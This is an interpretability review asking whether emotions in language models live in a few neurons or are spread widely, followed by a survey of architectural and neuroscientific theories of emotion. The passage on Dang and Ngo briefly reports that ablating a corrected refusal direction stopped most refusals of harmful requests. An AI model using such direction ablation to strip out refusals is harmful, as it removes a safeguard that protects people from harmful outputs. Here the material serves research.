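$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along dimension $i$. For 20 emotions in Gemma, the ratio was about 17 out of a possible 19. The choice of distance probably inflates this ratio. Gemma's classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy, so most pairs of emotions were almost equally far apart, and 20 equally distant points always need 19 dimensions. Fifty dimensions are also more than enough for 20 emotions, so the two results are compatible.

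However, the distances came only from comments that the models had labelled correctly, which for Gemma was about 19% of them. Ambiguous comments might give a less orderly map.

### Counting features instead of neurons

Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to measure spread. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built emotion spaces from such features in two model families, taken at about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the network's depth. Features from these spaces predicted human ratings of emotion across languages and could steer the emotion the models expressed.

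Shu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of features that could account for a model's emotion labels. They first kept the features that were most active for each emotion. They then zeroed each one, measured how much the emotion's logit changed, and kept those that mainly affected particular emotions. Finally, they removed the strongest features together and kept the smallest group beyond which removing more features made little difference. This method selects features by their effect as well as their activity, so it avoids the main weakness of choosing neurons by activation entropy alone.

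Across seven models, this left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per emotion in each layer that had any. Scaling only these features, each by its own learned multiplier, raised the models' average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.60 to 0.70. A few hundred features therefore influence how these models label emotions.

The spread also differed by emotion. Fear relied on the fewest features, and these had the strongest effects. Disgust relied on many weak features, some of them shared with anger. This partly matches the ML-AURA figures, in which fear had the fewest selective neurons. The results differ for surprise, which was concentrated by Shu's measure but had selective neurons almost everywhere by Reichman's.

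Feature counts and neuron counts measure different things. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, and thousands of neurons may write to it or respond to it, so 251 features could involve a large part of the network. An emotion can also need many features because its name covers several things. In some models, for example, the disgust features split into one group for contamination and bodily revulsion and another for offences against social norms.

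## Can both findings be true of the same model?

Both findings can, in principle, be true of the same model. A few neurons can supply most of an emotion signal while hundreds of others also respond to the emotion, because how much a neuron contributes to the signal is different from how selectively it responds. This explains much of the conflict between the studies, but not why some emotions persist after attempts to remove them.

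### A few large contributions and many small ones

In a model such as Llama, the projection score at a given token and layer is the sum of everything that components have added along the emotion direction so far:

$$h\cdot v_e=x_0\cdot v_e+\sum_j a_j\cdot v_e+\sum_i m_i\,(v_i\cdot v_e)$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_j$ is the output of attention head $j$, $m_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation, and $v_i$ is that neuron's fixed output vector. Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by their contributions, which are the terms of the last sum.

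Suppose four neurons each contribute 1.5 to the anger score of an angry text, 400 others each contribute 0.01, and nothing else contributes. The score is 6 + 4 = 10. Removing the four large contributors lowers it by 60%, while removing four of the others lowers it by 0.4%. Four neurons are enough to account for half of the score, but accounting for 90% takes 304. Whether the signal depends on a few neurons or on hundreds is therefore partly a matter of how much of the score one wants to explain.

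All 404 neurons could also be excellent detectors of anger. Suppose their average activation is zero in calm text. In angry text, each of the four rises by 3 and has an output vector that projects 0.5 onto the anger direction, so it adds 1.5 to the anger score. Each of the other 400 rises by 0.1 and projects 0.1, so it adds 0.01. If every neuron's activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half its rise, all 404 have an AUROC of about 0.92 and pass the 0.9 threshold that Reichman and colleagues used. AUROC depends only on how a neuron's activation ranks the texts, so it is unaffected by some activations being thirty times larger than others. It also doesn't depend on the neuron's output vector, so a perfect detector of anger could add nothing to the anger score, or even subtract from it.

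Removing the four neurons could activate later neurons that had been silent. If those neurons add 2 to the score, it ends up at 6 instead of 4, and an ablation experiment finds a loss of 40% instead of 60%.

Suppose the model labels a text angry whenever the score is above 5. Masking either the four neurons or the other 400 would leave a score of 6, so the model's answers would not change. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that neither group mattered.

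| Measurement | Result in the example | Studies of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's share of the score | 4 neurons supply 60% | Wang and colleagues |
| Fall in the score after ablating the 4 | 40% | Wang and colleagues |
| Number of selective neurons | 404 | Reichman and colleagues |
| Change in answers after masking the 4 | None | Lee and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues |
| Score after removing the whole direction | 0 | Tigges and colleagues |

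The sum is exact, but it counts only what each component itself writes along the direction. An early attention head might copy the word "furious" forward without writing anything along the anger direction. Its term in the sum would be zero, but if the four neurons are active only because of that head, removing it would lower the total by 6 points. A list of the largest contributors can therefore miss components that the signal depends on.

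### Sentiment in 2023

Tigges and colleagues found both localized and distributed patterns before the dispute about emotion began. They identified a single sentiment direction, traced a simple film-review task in the smallest GPT-2 model to nine attention heads, and found that models also store sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

Patching experiments connected the heads to the sentiment direction. Swapping the circuit's activations at the adjective and the verb between positive and negative reviews flipped the model's prediction 97% of the time and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Swapping only the part along the sentiment direction flipped the prediction 58.3% of the time and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. So most of this circuit's effect ran along that one direction, though a fair amount did not.

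Several layers can contribute to a signal that lies on a single direction. The team measured the sentiment score of the negated word in 27 phrases such as "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. The early score reflected the word alone, and later layers revised it to fit the context. The team suspects that MLP blocks do much of this revision. In their abstract, they credit a small subset of neurons as well as heads, but they studied the heads far more closely.

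The test on more natural text used Pythia-2.8b and film reviews that contained a comma and had been classified correctly by the model. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. If guessing would score 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. That 76% may be a slight overestimate, because an answer counted only if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens, so guessing could score below 50%.

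Removing the direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the commas' entire activations with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task lay along the sentiment direction. The commas matter less when the effect is measured by logit difference. Removing the direction at commas reduced that measure by 18%, about a quarter of the 71% reduction from removing it everywhere. Perhaps the comma ablation mostly flipped reviews that the model had classified correctly by a small margin.

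Sentiment was therefore concentrated in one direction and, for the simple task, in a few heads, but spread across tokens and layers. The case is imperfect because the nine heads belong to GPT-2 and the results on natural reviews come from Pythia. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that they probably missed some of the circuitry, either because it is distributed or because other components compensated for the damage. A model could also handle positive and negative sentiment this way but handle fear and disgust differently.

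### Removing a whole direction

If many components write to one emotion direction, removing that direction removes all their contributions along it at once. This should be a better test of whether a model depends on that signal than masking a few neurons, and several 2026 studies have tried it.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, looked for a valence direction without using positive or negative labels. Radwan collected about fifty short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction at every layer and token lowered accuracy at classifying film-review sentences by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions, three per model, lowered accuracy by an average of at most 0.88 points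 in any model.

Radwan measured these accuracies with a separate classifier, trained on each model's normal activations and then applied to the altered ones, rather than from the models' own answers. Such a classifier can fail even if the model still works normally. If every text, positive or negative, has a large component along the direction, removing that component shifts all the classifier's scores by a similar amount and may lead it to give the same answer every time. Qwen3-8B's score after the removal was 50.5%, about what a classifier that always gave the same answer would get. Retraining the classifier on the altered activations would show whether the information was gone, and asking the model for its own answer would show whether the removal affected its judgment.

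Another reason for doubt is that adding the direction changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models, even though removing it had the largest effect in a Qwen model and the smallest in Llama.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain how a component shared by all texts can spoil an ablation. They study the last layer, where the effect is simple enough to calculate. Removing a unit direction $u$ from the final residual stream $h$ changes the logits $\ell(h)$ to

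$$\ell(h)-s\sqrt d\,\cos(h,u)\,f_u$$

up to a positive factor that doesn't affect which token scores highest. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $s$ is the strength of the removal, and $f_u$ is a fixed list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. In other words, the ablation always pushes the same words down, and it pushes harder the more closely $h$ lines up with $u$. For happiness, these words include "joyful" and "delighted".

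Last-layer activations share a large common component, whatever the text is about. If $u$ overlaps with it, ablating $u$ also disturbs ordinary text. The ablation can also remove too little of the target behaviour, because less of $u$ captures that behaviour. Dang and Ngo remove the common component from $u$ before ablating. They tested this mainly on refusals of harmful requests, in eight models. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the outputs became repetitive nonsense after the usual ablation, compared with 1% after the corrected one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 86% of replies still began with a refusal after the usual ablation, compared with 19% after the corrected one. An ablation may therefore have a weak effect because the direction was poorly estimated, or a strong effect because it damaged the model generally.

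*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests emotion directions more carefully, using the models' own answers. The researchers found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They then removed the seven-dimensional subspace that the directions span from one layer, at the tokens of the text that the model had to classify as positive or negative.

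Fully removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points, but this comparison favors the emotion directions because removing them changed the activations much more. They accounted for 4.7% and 8.1% of the activations' squared length, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for the random subspaces. The same problem affects Radwan's random controls, which had the same length as the valence direction but may have removed much less of the activations.

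When the team scaled down the emotion removal so that it disturbed the activations no more than the random removal did, it still lowered the score by 2.4 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. The second difference is borderline because it is significant under only one of the team's two corrections for multiple tests. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction.

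The matched test shows that disturbing the emotion directions does more harm than an equal disturbance elsewhere, but its small numbers do not show that those directions hardly matter. Squared length grows with the square of the amount removed, so matching the random subspaces meant removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger one. Keeping the full removal and enlarging the control would better measure how much the models depend on the directions. By the team's figures, a random subspace would need about 42 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger one to remove as much.

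It is also unclear whether the loss is specific to emotion. The emotion subspace contained 41% to 59% of the squared length of a direction the team derived from sentiment labels, compared with about 1% for random subspaces. Removing the subspace may cause the loss mostly because it removes valence.

Even after full removal, the models kept about three-quarters of their above-chance accuracy on tweets. Pythia kept only a quarter on film reviews, but Tigges and colleagues had removed, at every layer, a direction trained for sentiment. A test on images gave an intermediate result. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, removing the span of six emotion vectors lowered accuracy at recognising emotions in pictures from 99.3% to 81.4% on one dataset and from 98.6% to 78.1% on another. Removing a single emotion's direction lowered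 accuracy less. In all these cases, removing the directions made the models less accurate, but they could still recognise emotion without them.

### Emotion in generated text

Dang and Ngo ran one of the few tests that remove an emotion direction and then examine what the model writes. They asked models for stories whose main character was happy, sad, angry or afraid, removed the matching direction at the last layer, and had another model judge which emotion each story conveyed. With removal at normal strength, across three models and three versions of the method, the stories used 17% fewer words for the emotion, but the share of stories whose emotion the judge recognised fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

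At triple strength, the corrected method cut emotion words by 60% and recognised emotion by 19 points for happiness, sadness and fear. But subtracting a component three times leaves twice as much of it pointing the other way, which is closer to steering against the emotion than to removing it. Triple strength also changed more than half of the models' answers to unrelated questions.

Anger was the hardest emotion to remove. Its direction most affected closing quotation marks, often after a question mark or exclamation mark, because angry characters in these stories shout. Ablation removed the shouting, but the model then expressed anger through the narration instead. Even with ablation at triple strength, the judge recognised anger in 88% of stories from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 90% before, and the model used more angry words than it had without ablation.

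Dang and Ngo conclude that this kind of ablation works for behaviours that a model decides within a few tokens, such as refusing, but only weakens behaviours spread over a whole text. Their measurements support this. Removing the corrected refusal direction changed the most likely next token in 70% to 97% of cases, compared with 5% to 15% for emotions. But a change at the last layer can affect the earlier layers, where the model plans the story, only through the words already written. The request for an angry character also stays in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that emotion is hard to filter out at the last layer, but not that the model could write an angry story with no anger direction anywhere in the network.

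In *The Pain Axis*, researchers did remove a direction throughout the network, but the models' replies had shown no distress to begin with.

### What the sum explains and what it leaves open

The table compares the main studies. For those that include several experiments, it shows the removal experiment most relevant here.

| Study | Model | Ability | Basis for selection | What they removed | What they measured |
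|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | Expression | Contribution to emotion direction | Top neurons or heads in every layer | Projection score |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | Recognition | Low activation entropy | Each emotion's neurons | Accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Recognition | Difference in mean activation | Part of the activity of 10% of neurons | Accuracy |
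| Zhao and colleagues | Three audio models | Recognition | Gap in activation rates | 0.5% of neurons | Accuracy |
| Tak and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3.2-1B | Recognition | Layer | Attention or MLP outputs | Accuracy |
| Reichman and colleagues | Five open models | Recognition | AUROC | Nothing | Selectivity, probe accuracy |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia-2.8b | Recognition | Trained sentiment direction | Direction, all layers | Accuracy, logit difference |
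| Radwan | Llama-3-8B, two Qwen3 models | Recognition | Main axis of nine averages | Direction, all layers | Separate classifier |
| *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* | Two Qwen2.5 models | Recognition | Differences between emotion averages | Subspace, one layer | Accuracy |
| Dang and Ngo | Three models | Expression | One emotion against three others | Direction, last layer | Emotion in stories |
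| *The Pain Axis* | 25 models | Expression | Pain against control sentences | Direction, all layers | Replies |

The sum explains why one team can find a few dominant neurons while another finds emotion information in most neurons. It also explains how a projection score can fall steeply while a model's answers stay the same. Both findings can be right, though this argument doesn't fix the separate problems with Reichman's percentages.

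Some emotions survive masking, such as anger and happiness in Lee's smaller model. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign of redundancy, but the masked neurons may have supplied little of the signal. Measuring the projection score before and after masking would distinguish these explanations, since the score should fall sharply only if the masked neurons supplied much of the signal. Lee's team did not report this comparison, but it takes little compute given the list of neurons.

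The signs of the contributions might also explain why masking sometimes raises accuracy, as it did for five of six emotions in Zheng's zeroing experiment. A neuron that is especially active in angry text may write against the anger direction, perhaps keeping the signal from growing too large. A selectivity rule would label it an anger neuron even though removing it would strengthen the anger signal. This is speculation, but the same calculation would test it.

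A harder problem is that the sum describes only one direction, which may not be the one that matters. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, adding the anger direction almost never made replies angry. Some accuracy also remains after researchers remove whole subspaces. It could come from other directions, a nonlinear code, or later layers that recover the emotion from the text.

The best evidence for a few dominant neurons comes from emotional expression, while most of the evidence for emotion being distributed widely comes from recognition. None of the studies in the table removed neurons or heads and checked whether the model's writing became less emotional, and none compared ablating components with ablating directions on the same model and task.

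### A fairer experiment

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good model for the comparison. Lee, Zheng, and Dang and Ngo have all studied it, and Reichman's main results come from its base version.

The task should produce text that is plainly emotional before anyone intervenes. Researchers could give the model a scene that implies anger without naming it, such as Keeman's scene about the emptied college fund, and ask it to continue in the father's voice. Each scene would need a neutral version of similar length. Researchers would use half of the scenes to find the anger direction and rank the components, and the other half to test them.

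The team would calculate each neuron's selectivity and its contribution to the difference in anger score between the two versions of a scene. Ranking the neurons by each measure would already show how far the two rankings agree. They would then ablate growing numbers of neurons, from one to all of them, first in order of contribution and then in order of selectivity, and do the same for heads. They could replace activations with their averages from the neutral scenes instead of setting them to zero, which disturbs the model less. The ablation has to cover every token, including the ones the model writes, because otherwise the model can recover the emotion from the scene.

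In parallel, researchers would remove the anger direction itself in steps, and then a larger subspace. They would also need to check that the signal was gone, because in *The Pain Axis*, one version of the ablation, which removed a slightly different direction at each layer, lowered the projection by only about 40%.

Each intervention needs a random control of the same size. The control for neurons is a set of random neurons that are about as active as the chosen ones and change the residual stream about as much, and the control for directions is a set of random subspaces large enough to remove an equal share of the activations. To measure the effect on the tested model's writing, human readers, or another model that isn't given the expected emotion, would choose the emotion that each continuation conveys and rate its strength. The tested model's answers to unrelated questions would show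 any general damage.

All the results could go on one graph, plotting the loss of anger in the text against the share of the anger score removed. If ablating twenty neurons removes 60% of the score and has the same effect on the text as removing 60% of the direction, those neurons would seem to matter mainly through what they write along that direction. If ablating them has a larger effect, they must also contribute to anger in some other way.

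To measure compensation, the team would repeat the ablations on fixed texts, once normally and once with all later components held at their usual values. The texts have to be fixed because the two runs can't be compared once the model writes different words. If the anger score falls further when the later components can't respond, the extra drop is the amount they normally compensate for.

If removing a few dozen neurons makes the model's text less angry, but removing matched random neurons doesn't, that would be strong evidence for localization in this model. A slow decline in anger as thousands of neurons are removed would favour a distributed signal. The model might also keep writing angry text when the anger score is held at its neutral level in every layer. In that case, the direction used to compute the score isn't necessary for expressing anger, and counting the neurons that write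 to it can't show how many the model needs to express anger.

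## What do architectural theories of emotion mean by global modulation?

An emotion signal can come from a few components and still have wide effects. Whether such an emotion counts as localized depends on how one defines emotion.

Architectural theories explain emotion by which processes a mind runs, how they communicate, and what can interrupt them. They agree that an emotion alters many processes at once, but disagree about whether the emotion causes that change or is the changed state itself. In what can be called signal theories, one process detects that something important has happened and redirects the others. In coordination theories, an emotion exists only once many parts are acting together.

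### Emotion as an interruption

The earliest of these theories is from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who assumed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that a mind can do very little at once. In a tenth of a second, about as long as the simplest reflex takes, it can handle only a few familiar items, perhaps seven. It pursues its goals through nested routines. Walking to a distant block, for example, means repeatedly walking the length of one block, crossing an intersection and checking the number. A new goal waits in a queue until the current routine ends, whether through success, a good enough result, impatience or discouragement.

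Queuing works for needs that build up slowly, such as hunger, but it is too slow for dangers such as a stone flying towards your head. Simon concluded that a mind also needs a noticing process, which runs almost continuously alongside everything else and can interrupt the current routine. He thought that much of what people call emotion is this interrupt system at work.

Three kinds of event can trigger the interruption: sudden or intense events in the surroundings, urgent bodily needs, and memories that arouse anxiety. The interruption replaces the current goals with new ones. It often also arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, and Simon assumed that this arousal produces the feelings of emotion. The new goals may guide a long series of actions, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. After dealing with the urgent need, the mind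 resumes the earlier task or abandons it, so an emotion has no fixed duration. If the trigger is intense and persistent, it can keep interrupting the response it set off, and behaviour becomes disorganised.

The noticing process could be tiny and still have a wide effect. In a mind like this, almost everything that happens at a given moment serves the goal at the top of the hierarchy, so replacing that goal changes almost everything below it. Simon didn't specify how large the process is, though he mentioned growing evidence that the lower brain centres play a role in motivation.

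Interruption is too common to be equated with emotion. One of Simon's examples of an existing interrupt system was EPAM, a computer model of rote learning that broke off its work when a new syllable appeared. Few people would say EPAM had an emotion each time. Simon also conceded that his theory probably doesn't explain the intense emotion people may feel while listening to music, since the music isn't interrupting anything.

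### Signals that set a mode

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) kept Simon's problem of competing goals but gave the signal a larger role. It describes a mind made of many semi-independent processors, each with its own goal, that exchange two kinds of message. Propositional messages have an internal structure, so they can call up a particular procedure or describe a particular fact. Emotion signals have no such structure and don't refer to anything. They spread through the system like hormones, turning some processors on and others off, which puts the whole system into a mode and keeps it there.

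In their example, you are watching television alone in an empty house when you hear a door open. The fright interrupts what you are doing, prepares you to escape or respond, and leaves you watchful for a while. You don't have to reason your way into this state, which helps because deliberate planning is slow and prone to mistakes.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed at least five basic modes. Each has a typical trigger, usually a change in the mind's estimate of how well a plan is going.

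| Mode | What has happened | What the mode favours |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Subgoals are being achieved | Continuing, with small changes to the plan |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed or an active goal is lost | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stopping, watching closely, escaping |
| Anger | Something is frustrating an active plan | Trying harder, or attacking |
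| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerning taste | Rejecting the substance, or withdrawing |

A signal that selects one of five modes needs to carry only about 2.3 bits, not counting its strength, so a simple source could supply it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird didn't identify a source, but they suggested that the signals might travel along non-specific nerve pathways when a quick response is needed, and perhaps through peptides or other chemicals when the state has to last.

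A mode narrows an animal's options and changes their priority, but the animal still has to choose among them. A frightened mammal may freeze, flee or fight, whereas an insect that detects a particular cue performs a fixed sequence of movements. Control in this sense requires more than changing what a system does next, so it excludes reflexes.

The facial and bodily changes usually last seconds or at most a few minutes, while a mood can continue for hours. Either may outlast the event that caused it.

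Two parts of the theory limit what a small source could do. First, Oatley and Johnson-Laird define the intensity of an emotion by how much of the system has entered the mode and how firmly it is locked in. A strong signal that most processors did not respond to would therefore produce a weak emotion. Second, the mode is necessary but not sufficient for the full emotion, which in adults typically also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened.

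They illustrate this with a man named Xavier, who promises to feed his friend Yolande's cat while she is away. He forgets, remembers a day before her return, and finds the cat gone. His anxiety turns into remorse as he realises that Yolande will see him as untrustworthy, which contradicts his view of himself. The signal could put Xavier's mind into the sadness mode, but turning that sadness into remorse also requires a memory of the promise, a model of what Yolande will think and a model of himself. So even in a signal theory, a small source may explain only what remorse shares with disappointment or grief.

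### Fast alarms and slow grief

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed a more explicit candidate for a small source of global modulation, an alarm system. *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (Sloman, 2001) divides the human mind into three layers that work at the same time. A reactive layer responds directly to what it detects, a deliberative layer predicts the results of possible actions, and a third layer monitors and partly controls the other two. Because some of this processing is slow compared with events in the world, the mind also needs the alarm system, which takes inputs from all over the mind, detects patterns that call for urgent action, and sends control signals back to many parts of it.

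The alarm has to be fast, so it matches patterns without working out what they imply. Sloman calls it "stupid" for this reason, so it will make mistakes, though it can learn. He lists the brainstem and the limbic system, including the amygdala, among its possible locations in the brain.

An alarm of this kind explains being startled or frozen with terror, which Sloman classes as primary emotions. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension about a risky plan or relief that it worked, also need the ability to imagine what might happen or might have happened. Tertiary emotions, such as infatuation and humiliation, involve partly losing control of one's attention. Sloman doubts that newborn babies can have these emotions, because a mind must have some control over its attention before it can lose that control. Terror and humiliation may both be emotional states, but there is no reason to expect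 the same part of the mind to produce them.

Emotions also differ in how long they last. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, argues that grief and jealousy can persist for long periods as dispositions that show only occasionally. A widow absorbed in a chess game may not feel or show her grief, but a reminder or the end of the game can bring it back. If that is right, global modulation can't mean that an emotion changes every process at every moment. It may be enough that the emotion could take over many processes under the right conditions.

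### Chemical patterns

In the brain, neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Fellous (1999), in *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion*, proposed that an emotional state is the pattern of these effects across many brain structures at a given time.

This is partly a signal theory, but Fellous rejects both the idea of an emotional centre and the idea that emotion is the diffuse effect of some chemical. In his view, emotion depends on which structures the chemicals affect and how. For example, modulating a memory structure changes learning and recall, while modulating a reflex pathway changes a simple movement.

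His account of the amygdala shows how this could work. When researchers injected drugs that block certain noradrenaline receptors into the amygdalae of rats after training, the rats remembered less about what to avoid. The effect depended on the dose and timing, and injecting noradrenaline as well reversed it. Research he cites suggests the memories are stored elsewhere and the amygdala adjusts how strongly other structures store them. Noradrenaline in turn modulates the amygdala, opioids and the inhibitory transmitter GABA restrain the noradrenaline system, and acetylcholine carries the amygdala's influence to the rest of the brain.

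An emotion would affect some processes more than others. Fellous places behaviours on a scale from reflexes through drives and instincts to cognition, with neuromodulation playing a larger role at each step. Fear, for example, may hardly affect a knee jerk but greatly affect planning. To show that an emotion has broad effects, we should therefore find effects on several kinds of behaviour, though not necessarily on all of them.

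Fellous doesn't assign the state a typical duration or a single kind of trigger. Simple stimuli may act mainly through the midbrain and complex ones through the frontal cortex, with the amygdala and hippocampus in between. Drugs can also alter the chemical pattern directly. Brain activity and the chemical pattern change each other, so neither comes first. The cells that release a neuromodulator may be few, but they would be sources of the state rather than the state itself.

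Fellous acknowledged that the proposal was largely untested and that the patterns might be too variable and pervasive to characterise emotional states at all.

### Emotion as coordination

The psychologist Klaus Scherer moves further away from the idea of a signal. In his component process model, an emotion is an episode in which several systems that usually work fairly independently become synchronized. These systems evaluate events, regulate the body, prepare actions, express emotion, and produce subjective feeling. An episode begins when a person evaluates an event as relevant to their major concerns, and ends when the systems are no longer synchronized.

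Lewis (2005), in *Bridging emotion theory and neurobiology through dynamic systems modeling*, describes the evaluation in Scherer's model as five increasingly comprehensive checks that repeat throughout the event. The early checks are fast and concern what the senses detect, while the later ones require conscious attention. A component that performed an early check could help start an emotion, but its activity wouldn't be an emotion by itself. A racing heart without any change in evaluation, motivation or expression wouldn't be one either.

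Marc Lewis, a developmental psychologist, objects that most theories of this kind still treat evaluation as the cause and emotion as the effect. There is plenty of evidence that emotion also influences evaluation. Anxious people, for example, pay more attention to words related to anxiety. Lewis therefore argues that evaluation and emotion develop together through feedback.

Suppose a colleague makes an ambiguous remark. You feel slightly irritated, so you pay more attention to the colleague's tone, which makes the remark seem more insulting and irritates you further. Lewis calls the remark the trigger and the escalation self-amplification. Eventually the process reaches self-stabilization, where the irritation and the belief that the colleague was rude support each other. Repeated episodes can consolidate into lasting traits. The parts of this process together produce an overall pattern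 that constrains what each part does next.

A very small event could set off such a process, and the intensity of the result needn't match the size of the trigger. The state lasts for as long as the feedback sustains it. Lewis accepts that the brain also uses global signals. He thinks neuromodulation helps to integrate the parts, along with feedback between brain structures and synchronized neural activity. The two groups of theories can therefore include many of the same mechanisms.

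In a commentary on the article, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (2005), who studied emotional circuits in animals, called dynamic systems approaches "a compelling metaphor" that raised more difficult empirical questions than it answered. This objection is serious because almost any emotional episode involves parts that influence one another, and it is hard to see what observation would count against so general a claim. Lewis presented the model as a working hypothesis within a broader framework. Replying to the commentaries, Lewis (2005) reported general agreement that emotion involves nonlinear causes, meaning among other things that effects need not be proportional to their causes, but people could agree on that and still disagree about where an emotion starts.

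### When would a small source be enough?

Signal theories allow a few components to start an emotion, as long as their effects are widespread. In coordination theories, the same components could be at most a trigger for it.

The difference is like that between a fire alarm and rhythmic applause. A single alarm can empty a building, and how the alarm works explains most of the evacuation. Rhythmic applause may start with one person, but that person's clapping isn't itself rhythmic applause, and the audience may keep clapping in time after they stop.

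Researchers could test this by activating the supposed source of an emotion, waiting for the state to develop, and then switching the source off. The state should fade if a continuing signal holds the system in its mode, as Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose, and continue if the parts sustain one another. It could also continue under Simon's theory, because the new goals stay in place after the interruption. A second experiment would let the signal reach every part while preventing the parts from influencing one another. If the parts still changed, a signal theorist could call the result an emotion, whereas Scherer or Lewis would see a set of separate reactions, a disagreement that is partly about how to use the word "emotion".

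The table summarises the theories. The last column is an interpretation, because most of the theorists didn't discuss the size of the source directly.

| Theory | Trigger | What changes | Duration | Could the source be small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | An urgent need | The current goals | Until the need is met or dropped | Yes |
| Oatley and Johnson-Laird | A change in how a plan is going | The mode of the whole system | Seconds to hours | Yes, for the basic mode |
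| Sloman | From a danger pattern to a humiliating thought | Action, thought or control of attention | Moments to long periods | Yes, for alarms |
| Fellous | Events or drugs, by several routes | How many brain structures respond | As long as the chemical pattern lasts | The chemical's source, but not the state |
| Scherer | An event relevant to major concerns | Several systems, which synchronize | One episode | Only as a trigger |
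| Lewis | Any event that starts the feedback | Evaluation and emotion together | As long as feedback sustains it | Only as a trigger |

Despite their differences, these theories suggest four criteria for an emotion-like global state. It should affect several kinds of process, such as attention, memory and planning, and not just one kind of output. It should change the system's priorities and be able to displace what the system was doing. It should outlast the event that triggered it, and that event should matter to the system's own goals or needs.

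No single criterion is enough to make a state an emotion. Caffeine affects many processes for hours, but it does so whether or not anything important has happened. A ringing telephone can take control of attention, but the effect usually ends once you learn that the caller has the wrong number. Even all four criteria together don't settle every case, since hunger seems to meet them, yet Oatley and Johnson-Laird count it as a motivation, not an emotion. Meeting all four also wouldn't show that a system feels anything, because each criterion concerns what a state does.

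### Does each emotion have its own place in the brain?

The brain is a useful test case because researchers can record from it, stimulate it and study people who are missing part of it. *The Brain Basis of Emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many brain-imaging experiments to test whether each emotion has its own region. The leading candidates were the amygdala for fear, the insula for disgust, the orbitofrontal cortex for anger and the anterior cingulate cortex for sadness.

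A region had to be active in most experiments on the emotion (consistency) but not in experiments on other emotions (specificity). Lindquist and colleagues found little evidence that any region met both criteria. The amygdala, for instance, also responds during other emotions and to things that are merely new or important. They concluded that the brain constructs emotions from general-purpose networks that also serve perception, memory and other functions.

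Defenders of specific emotions replied that this was the wrong test. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino argued in a commentary that each emotion could have a distinctive network even if none had a region of its own, because the same region could do different jobs in different networks. An earlier meta-analysis by Vytal and Hamann (2010) had found patterns of brain activity that distinguished the basic emotions from one another.

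Stimulating or removing parts of the brain also provides evidence that imaging can't. In experiments that Fellous reviews, stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, a small area deep in the brain, made cats arch their backs and raise their hair, and raised their blood pressure. Researchers called this response "sham rage" because they assumed the cats felt nothing. Removing the area made cats placid. The experiments show that a small area can produce a coordinated expression of anger, the sort of finding Panksepp wanted theories to build on. But they don't show that the area evaluates insults or generates the experience of anger.

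Imaging is also poorly suited to finding small sources. A typical measurement covers a cube of tissue a few millimetres across, which can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two groups of neurons with opposite roles could lie within the same cube. The brainstem is especially hard to image because its structures are small. *The Brainstem in Emotion* (Venkatraman, Edlow and Immordino-Yang, 2017) states that earlier research on humans mostly focused on the cortex, even though the brainstem plays critical roles in the networks for arousal, bodily regulation, movement and bodily sensation on which emotions depend.

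The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against the idea that each emotion has its own large brain region. It is much weaker evidence against signal theories, which require a source with wide effects but don't require that a scanner can detect it or that it serves only one emotion.

### Panic without an amygdala

Studies of damage seem more direct, although losing an emotion along with a brain region does not prove that the emotion was located there. In early studies, monkeys that had lost both temporal lobes no longer showed fear or anger, and they readily approached humans and handled snakes. Later work traced much of this change to the amygdala.

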